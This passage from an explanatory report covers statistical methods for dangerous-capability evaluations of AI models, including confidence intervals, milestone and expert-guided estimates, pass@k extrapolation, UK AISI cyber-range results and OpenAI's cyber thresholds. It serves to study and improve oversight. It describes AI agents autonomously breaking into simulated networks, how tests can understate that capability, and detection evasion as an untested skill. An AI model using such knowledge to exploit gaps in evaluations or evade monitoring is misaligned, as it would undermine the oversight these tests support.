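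Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals miss in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by simulating 80,000 test results from models with known success rates. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The approximation is much worse when success is rare. If the true solve rate is 1%, 100 runs produce no success 37% of the time, and the interval then includes only zero. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

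Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice. When the purpose is to rule out a dangerous ability, however, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

| Method (95%) | 0 successes in 10 | 1 success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0% | −8.6 to 28.6% |
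| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 30.8% | 0.25 to 44.5% |
| Wilson | 0 to 27.8% | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2 to 28.5% | 2.3 to 41.3% |

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible solve rates before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all solve rates as equally likely, c successes in n runs give a beta distribution over solve rates from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c. Its average after ten failures and no successes is 1/12, or 8.3%. Testers can also use this distribution to calculate the chance of success in future runs, which an ordinary confidence interval does not provide.

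The estimate depends heavily on the prior when successes are rare. After ten failures, the uniform prior implies a 90% chance that the model will succeed at least once in the next 100 runs. Testers might instead choose a prior with an average of 5% because models have rarely solved similar tasks. If that prior is a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9, which has the same weight as the uniform prior, the chance is about 20%. If a trigger uses a Bayesian estimate, the policy should fix the prior beforehand, just as it should fix the number of runs.

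Bowyer and colleagues also warn about clustered questions, such as several questions about the same passage of text. Repeated runs of a task form a cluster too. The model in the earlier ten-task example succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, which would give an exact interval of about 37% to 57% if the runs were independent. If the ten tasks represent a wider class of attacks, the differences between them matter more, and a rough calculation based on them gives 17% to 77%. More runs on the same ten tasks would barely narrow that range.

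### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Testers can estimate how often a model would solve a task, even if it never finishes one, by measuring its success on each part. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into stages, each ending in a milestone, and run the model several times from a prepared state at the start of each stage. They then multiply the stage success rates to estimate the solve rate for the whole task.

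If a task has four stages and a model passes each stage it reaches 30% of the time, its solve rate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81%, or about one run in 123. A hundred runs of the full task would all fail 44% of the time. A hundred runs of each stage would produce about 30 successes per stage.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows why this gives a steadier estimate. With N complete runs, the variance of the estimated solve rate divided by p², where p is the true rate, is (1/p − 1)/N. With N runs of each stage, it is approximately the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N over the stages, where pᵢ is the success rate of stage i. In the four-stage example, the values of 1/pᵢ − 1 add up to 9.3, compared with 122.5 for the complete task, so the variance is about 13 times smaller. With N = 100, the standard error falls from 0.90 to 0.25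 percentage points.

This comparison somewhat favours milestones, since a complete run that fails early may cost less than four separate stage runs. If every failed run stopped immediately, the budget for the 400 stage runs would cover about 282 complete runs. Those would give a standard error of 0.53 points, which is still less precise than the milestone estimate.

A precise estimate can still be wrong, because multiplying the success rates of the stages is valid only if every solution passes through all the milestones in the stated order, and if the model does as well from a prepared state as from one it reaches on its own. A prepared state may be tidier than the model's own work, which would make the next stage too easy. It may also contain choices that the model would not have made and cannot interpret.

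### Testing the milestone method

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with actual solve rates on ten tasks, several of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved running Python code, using a computer terminal, and solving logic and mathematics problems. One required the model to follow a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. The researchers chose tasks in which each stage depended on the previous one, as the method requires. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

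The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times. For every stage after the first, they started the model from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage. They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the model to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order, while outcome grading considered only the final answer.

| Task (number of stages) | Solve rate, strict | Solve rate, outcome | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Expert best-of-N |
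|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2) | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program (2) | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
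| Freon volume (2) | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Food sales (2) | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% |
| Double then double (8) | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates worked well, and only one of the ten tasks had a solve rate outside its estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Under outcome grading, seven had solve rates above the interval. The model had often reached the right answer without passing the milestones as planned. On the scavenger hunt, 79% of runs produced the correct final answer, but only 46% also met every milestone in order.

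The "true" rates are also uncertain, because each comes from only 100 runs. Chance could easily explain the excess over the upper limit on the marathon and Collatz tasks, which was less than two percentage points. The gaps on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, about 31 and 26 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

Milestones are meant for tasks that models rarely solve, but only one of the ten tasks was of that kind. On that task, agent script, the estimated success rate was 0.1%, but the model succeeded in 3 of 100 runs. An evaluator relying on the estimate would have missed a trigger set at 1%. One task is weak evidence of how large the error usually is when success is rare, but the cause of the error is likely to be common in hacking, because an attacker can often enter a network through a different machine or use a stolen password instead of a software flaw. Højmark and colleagues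 expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex, because fixed milestones then cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones would do better on most of the tasks. The method would still have the same problem, since more capable models may well find more routes to a solution that the testers did not foresee.

### Letting an expert choose the steps

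If a model cannot pass a stage, Phuong and colleagues use a second method, expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible continuations, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one likely to make progress, and the task continues from there. The expert's choices produce successes that would otherwise be rare, and the testers then estimate how unlikely those successes would have been without help.

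They estimate the solve rate from the position of each continuation the expert chooses. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the estimated probability of that step is 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the estimated solve rate. In information theory terms, the expert supplies log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help at each step, or one bit when choosing the first continuation.

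This formula halves the estimate even for steps on which the model needs no help. If a model would complete a ten-step task every time, and the expert always accepts its first proposal, the estimate is still (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. In the experiment's simplest task, "double then double", the model had to submit 1, then keep doubling the number. It succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, which is about what eight accepted first proposals would give, (1/2)^8.

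Højmark and colleagues ran each task three times, with 16 proposals at each step, and their estimates were too low on all ten tasks. They left failed runs out of the average because a failure would count as infinitely many bits of help. That should raise the estimates, so it cannot explain why they were too low.

The estimates also had little relation to the actual solve rates, so testers cannot fix them by multiplying by a constant. Højmark and colleagues show that no general conversion from bits to solve rates can exist. Adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but leaves the solve rate nearly unchanged. With enough trivial steps, an easy task will have as many bits as a hard one.

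The error comes from how the formula weights continuations. Choosing continuations and then correcting for the choice is a form of importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. The correct weight for each continuation is its probability under the model divided by its probability under the expert's selection. If nearly every continuation makes progress, the weight should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. Bits of help may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task with the same expert, but they cannot show whether a model has reached a solve rate specified in a policy.

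### When the model fails every stage

Models sometimes fail every run even on single stages of a task. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, two early Google models, on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Both failed all ten unguided runs at every stage. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the reported upper limit on the solve rate was below one in 2,700.

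Ten failures on an undivided task are consistent with a solve rate of up to 31%. Much of the information that stages appear to add comes from the assumptions. Phuong and colleagues gave each stage a separate uniform prior, so after ten failures at each stage, the average estimate is 1/12 per stage and (1/12)^4, or about one in 21,000, for the whole four-stage task. Dividing the task into more stages lowers the estimate even if the model never succeeds at any of them. With eight stages and ten failures at each, the average would have been about one in 430 million.

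A shared cause can also make the product far too low. Suppose the model takes a good approach in 30% of its runs and passes all four stages, and takes a bad approach in the other 70% and passes none. Testing the stages separately would give 30% for each and a product of 0.81%, but the true solve rate is 30%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-stage version of this example and note that if the stages may depend on each other in any way, testing them separately gives no tighter limit than testing the complete task.

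Their main subject is what happens when an agent can keep trying. A solve rate of 0.81% describes a single pass through the four stages, but an attacker may not have to start again after each failure. Suppose the model that passes each stage 30% of the time gets 20 attempts, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row and has about a 10% chance of finishing. Its chance rises to about 89% if it keeps all its progress, because any four successes are then enough.

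Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this distinction to the Gemini record of 40 failures. They use it to calculate how many stage attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure erases all progress, the limit is 169 attempts by a formula and 185 by a longer computer calculation, but if the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten.

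The number of tests needed also depends on whether failures erase progress. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-stage task, testers would need about 1,200 failed stage runs if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Real intrusions are often closer to keeping all progress, because a stolen password still works after a later step fails. A cyber range that restarts from the beginning after every failed run can make a patient attacker look much weaker than it is.

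These limits hold only if, in real use, the agent's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the rate in the prepared tests, whatever has happened earlier, and the agent cannot finish the task without passing every stage. The prepared tests cannot confirm either condition.

### Extrapolating to many attempts

The milestone method uses progress within a single task, while another approach uses results from a whole benchmark to predict how many tasks a model would solve with far more attempts. The pass@k formula described earlier works only for k up to the number of runs performed, so predicting beyond that requires a statistical model of how success grows with more attempts.

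In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at mathematics and programming problems. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts followed a power law, a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and benchmark. Once the model solves most problems, the negative logarithm is close to the share still unsolved. If b = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would then cut the unsolved share to about a tenth of its previous value.

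For a single problem, the chance that every independent attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a set of problems, the average failure rate falls more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to variation in difficulty. Easy problems are soon solved, and progress then depends on a few problems with extremely low solve rates.

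Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks with solve rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The expected share solved at least once is 19% after ten attempts per task, 43% after a hundred, 68% after a thousand and 91% after ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same amount, because it makes one more group of tasks likely to be solved at least once.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that success follows a power law with exponent b if the density of tasks at a very low solve rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions, only this pattern produces a power law. They checked this against 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the law when attacked, because the attackers succeeded on every prompt within their budget and no very hard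 prompts were left to slow the rise in the success rate.

A benchmark of only expert-level hacking tasks may have a quite different pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to report striking patterns.

### How accurate the predictions are

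The simplest way to extrapolate is to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several faults in this method. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also depend on easy tasks and the later part on hard ones.

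For example, suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It is 90% after one attempt and 16% after ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives an unsolved share of 0.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share is 5%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how solve rates are distributed across the benchmark. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and choose the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The predicted pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution, where p is a task's solve rate. They also give extra runs to the tasks with the fewest successes, because the hardest tasks determine the result when k is large. In simulations, this helped most when a benchmark had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. On the real data, they could not easily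 separate the effect of the extra runs from that of the new fitting method.

They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaking prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts for each item. In one comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, at most about 100 per item on average, to predict success at larger numbers of attempts (k). Straight-line predictions often exceeded 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the new one, consistently underestimated success at large k. The new method's predictions were closest to the recorded results, and on the mathematics problems they had the lowest mean squared error for nearly every budget and value of k.

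A beta distribution fitted to the earlier ten-task example has α ≈ 0.37 and β ≈ 0.40, and predicts a pass@100 of about 90%. The prediction depends largely on the two tasks with no successes. Pass@100 cannot exceed 80% if the model can never solve them, but is close to 100% if it solves each in 5% of runs.

The beta model assumes that every task has a solve rate above zero, so its predictions always approach 100% as k grows. But a task's true solve rate may be zero, either because the AI model lacks knowledge that the task requires or because the task is broken. Testers can detect broken tasks by having a person try to solve them, but no finite number of failures can distinguish a solve rate of zero from a rate of one in a million.

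The method also assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts in which the model reflects on earlier failures or repairs its code after seeing an error, so their predictions do not cover attackers who learn from their mistakes. The recorded data contain 10,000 attempts per item, too few to check predictions of solve rates below about one in 10,000.

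### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared

Some harmful behaviour is so rare that it never appears in testing but becomes likely once millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calculates how likely each test query is to produce a particular harmful output, instead of waiting for that output to appear. These probabilities may all be tiny, but the researchers use the highest ones to estimate how often a query in real use would be much more likely to produce the output.

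The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's upper tail. One version fits a Gumbel tail, a curve from extreme-value statistics, to the highest values. It predicted the frequency of dangerous queries well, even though none had appeared in the test set. A log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extreme values, which caused it to severely underestimate how often dangerous queries would occur.

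Hacking tasks are harder to treat this way. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers often measured the probability of particular keywords, because the probability of a complete answer was usually too small. A successful intrusion may involve hundreds of commands, and many different sequences can work. Testers could measure how likely the model is to issue one crucial command, but this would underestimate a model that gets in without it.

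## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

UK AISI has tested many models on the same simulated networks. Its results show how different aggregation rules would treat a real series of models, from those that never completed an attack to those that completed it in every run.

The UK government founded UK AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute measures what models can do, but no score on its tests obliges a developer to act, so any trigger applied to these results is hypothetical. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of the institute said that the institute models its ranges on the most worrying targets partly to inform regulation and major policy decisions.

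### Limits of capture-the-flag tests

The institute's "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, and those at the highest, "expert", typically require at least ten years' experience. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of runs on expert tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

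Ghanem gave several reasons why CTF scores are a poor guide to real attacks. Most challenges use only Linux servers, while corporate networks also contain Windows machines. The target is usually a handful of small virtual environments that can all connect to each other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout, and there are few false leads. A player only has to find the flag, not get data out of the network or cause any other effect. Challenges rarely include realistic monitoring, although Ghanem said a model's ability to avoid detection is probably the first thing he would want to check. He added that much of a real intrusion is too boring for a competition, but that the difference between models and people may matter most in that work.

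### What the model gets and what counts as a finish

The range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, because there are many ways to get in and the institute wants to know what a model can do once inside. It uses a simple agent scaffold with standard security-testing tools. The model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines.

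UK AISI divides this attack into 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and measures progress by the number of steps completed. A run counts as a finish only if the model completes all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learns whether it has completed the task but gets no signal about partial progress. When a run becomes too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary.

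Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the second range, "Cooling Tower", as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Such systems run physical equipment.

Neither range has active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. UK AISI therefore concludes only that a model that finishes a range can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has gained access to them.

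### Three triggers applied to the results

In the April tests, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and never finished it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, but could not complete Cooling Tower.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

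The table applies three possible triggers to these results: at least one finish, finishes in at least half the runs, and finishes in at least 80% of them. The intervals for the solve rate are exact, at the 95% level.

| Model and range | Finishes | Interval | One finish | Half of runs | 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | No | No | No |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Yes | No | No |
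| Mythos Preview (newer), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview (newer), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Yes | No | No |

A duty triggered by finishing a range once would have applied to Mythos Preview in April and to GPT-5.5 in May. If the trigger were finishing in half the runs, the duty would have applied only to the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, and only if success on one of the two ranges was enough. None of these models would have met the 80% trigger.

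The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and the April one in 3 of 10, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

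Ten runs are also too few to make the half-of-runs trigger reliable. If the true solve rate were exactly 30% for the April checkpoint and 60% for the newer one, the April checkpoint would meet the trigger in 15% of repeat tests and the newer one would miss it in 17%.

The first finish on Cooling Tower is further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, though three finishes is also a small number. UK AISI points out that later versions of the same model can be much more capable, even without a new release. A policy that requires testing only when a company announces a new model could miss such a gain.

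More runs give a model more chances to finish at least once, so a threshold triggered by a single finish would not have been equally easy for all models to reach. In the April comparison, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had ten full-length runs each, while four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had five each.

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI use a stricter rule for CTF tasks and other benchmarks. They run each task five times and count it as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeed, to exclude lucky one-off successes. A model that solves a task in 30% of runs would meet this rule 47% of the time, compared with 83% if one success were enough. The stricter rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but it would often miss an attack that a model can carry out in 30% of runs.

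### Steps completed and finished attacks

The average number of steps completed shows progress before any model finishes. Opus 4.6 and much weaker models never finished The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack. A regulator that counted only finishes would not have seen from its score that models were getting close.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the average number of steps completed to compare models that anyone can download with ones available only through their developers. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months before it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

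But an average may not show whether a model ever completes the attack. Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, and the average would have been the same if every run had stopped at step 22 without stealing the database. Three of the runs completed all 32 steps, while the other seven averaged only about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's 16. Most of the gap between the two models came from the three complete runs.

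Steps also differ in difficulty, and the designers decide where one ends and the next begins. If they split an easy step in two, a model that completes it gets a higher step count without being more capable. A stall is also hard to interpret because, as UK AISI notes, the model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a plan over a long attack. UK AISI treats the range comparison in its July post as weaker evidence than the narrow suite because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

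Cooling Tower shows why testers need to look at where a run stopped. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so its failure to finish revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Average steps would therefore suit an alert threshold, while finishes are better evidence that a model has reached the capability threshold itself.

### How the token budget changes the score

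Testers limit the number of tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each run. On The Last Ones the limit was up to 100 million, and UK AISI found that no model could complete the range with fewer than 30 million. If a policy had capped runs at 10 million, every model would have scored zero and none of the three triggers would have been useful.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it lowers scores most on the tasks that matter most for a dangerous-capability test. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens, and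 some took 50 million.

Even the larger budgets may be too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving on CTF tasks at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint levelled off after completing, on average, most of the steps.

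An attacker with a fixed token budget must choose between a few long runs and many short ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on The Last Ones the short runs would all fail. McFadyen and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern on programming and mathematics tasks that models solve with computer tools. Ten short runs outperformed one long run only when the total budget was at least half the maximum they tested. A policy that states the number of runs is therefore incomplete unless it also states their length.

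UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A criminal with $10,000 could therefore pay for about 117 runs with Opus 4.6. That model's ten failures do not rule out a solve rate of 2%. At that rate, the criminal would have a 91% chance of finishing at least once in 117 runs, if the network were undefended and allowed unlimited fresh starts.

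For safety thresholds, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same test conditions and over the same wide range of budgets. They also advise testers to publish scores at many budgets, because scores at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do, and those at low budgets indicate what people with less money could do.

### The 80% time horizon and its ceiling

UK AISI bases its cyber time horizon on the narrow suite and a success rate of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

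In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though the institute could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

By then the suite was too easy to measure the best models. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and solved the sixth after the institute removed the token limit. Without tasks long enough for a model to start failing, testers can tell that its time horizon is long but can't estimate its length.

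The models achieved these near-perfect scores with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. A low limit is sensible for tracking a trend but unsuitable for a trigger meant to rule out a dangerous ability, because the limit itself would partly account for a low score.

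Six tasks are also a small sample. Even if a model solves all six every time, the share of tasks of that length that it can solve could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. This calculation generously treats the six as a random sample of long tasks, although the institute's designers chose them.

### A harder range

After models had finished both ranges, UK AISI built harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers planted no route to the target. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has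 to obtain a credential that gives it control of the research systems.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

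Both Astra models meet all three triggers, and GPT-5.6 Sol meets none. GPT-6 Astra would still have a 92% solve rate if the interrupted run were counted as a failure. None of the three models succeeded only occasionally, so a regulator could not have relied on a few early successes as a warning. Even 12 successes in 12 runs do not prove an 80% solve rate, because the exact confidence interval starts at 74%. Testers would need 17 successes in a row to raise that lower bound above 80%.

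The choice of statistic also affects how quick the attack seems. Engadget's headline used the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A fault in the range matters more than any of these differences, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Every run had this advantage, so more runs could not correct for it. The 23 successes are strong evidence that the Astra models can take over this network from inside, but they do not show whether the models could have broken through the outer layer.

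The range had no security team to respond to the attack, and UK AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

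UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The institute plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. A trigger based on Zero Energy would have to specify the starting position, because a model might succeed in every run from inside but rarely or never from outside.

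## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels

Nobody has to act on UK AISI's scores, but a developer's own policy can require it to act on the results of similar tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but it still used the 2025 wording when it placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

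### What each level means and requires

| Level | A model reaches it if it can | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Meet its High standard for security controls, and add safeguards against misuse before external release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
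| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Neither definition includes a score or a success rate. A model that breaks into a hardened target in one run out of a hundred might count as automating the operation, as might one that succeeds every time. The definitions also don't quantify "reasonably hardened" or "many".

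OpenAI has also described the High level in different ways. In December 2025, it said a High model can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The framework requires only "operationally relevant" flaws, which may already be public, so a model could reach High under one description but not the other.

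Before running each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then reviews the scores along with all other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper study, such as testing by human experts. If every score is below its threshold, the group may clear the model but does not have to. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

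OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the same level without comparable ones. It must announce the reduction, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### How OpenAI counts successful runs

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model released that February, explains how OpenAI tests whether a model has reached the High level. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI tests each skill with its own benchmark and aggregation rule.

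| Benchmark | Skill | Runs per task | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level CTF challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | 16 | pass@12 |
| CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 3 | pass@1, the mean solve rate |
| Cyber range with 15 scenarios | Whole attacks | 16 | A scenario is passed if at least one run succeeds |

The CTF rule gives a lot of credit for rare success. If a model solves a challenge in one of 16 runs, the standard formula gives a pass@12 of 75%, and two successes give 95%. OpenAI also says it records the metric "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If it picks the best 12 runs, a single success gives 100%.

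In CVE-Bench, the model must attack a web application remotely, without its source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, and the test measures whether the model finds them consistently. Repeated attempts cost money and can alert systems that watch for large-scale probing.

A mean solve rate is a poor measure of consistency, however, as the τ-bench results showed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, 87%. Technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the 40 challenges. With three runs on each, these percentages correspond to 92 and 89 successes out of 102. The totals set limits on what each model would have scored under two other rules:

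| Rule | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Mean solve rate (published) | 87% | 90% |
| Solved in at least one of three runs | 88–100% | 91–100% |
| Solved in all three runs | 62–85% | 71–88% |

The last rule, pass^3, comes closest of the three to what OpenAI wants to measure. The ranges overlap so much that the older model could have been more consistent, and only the results for each task could show which model was.

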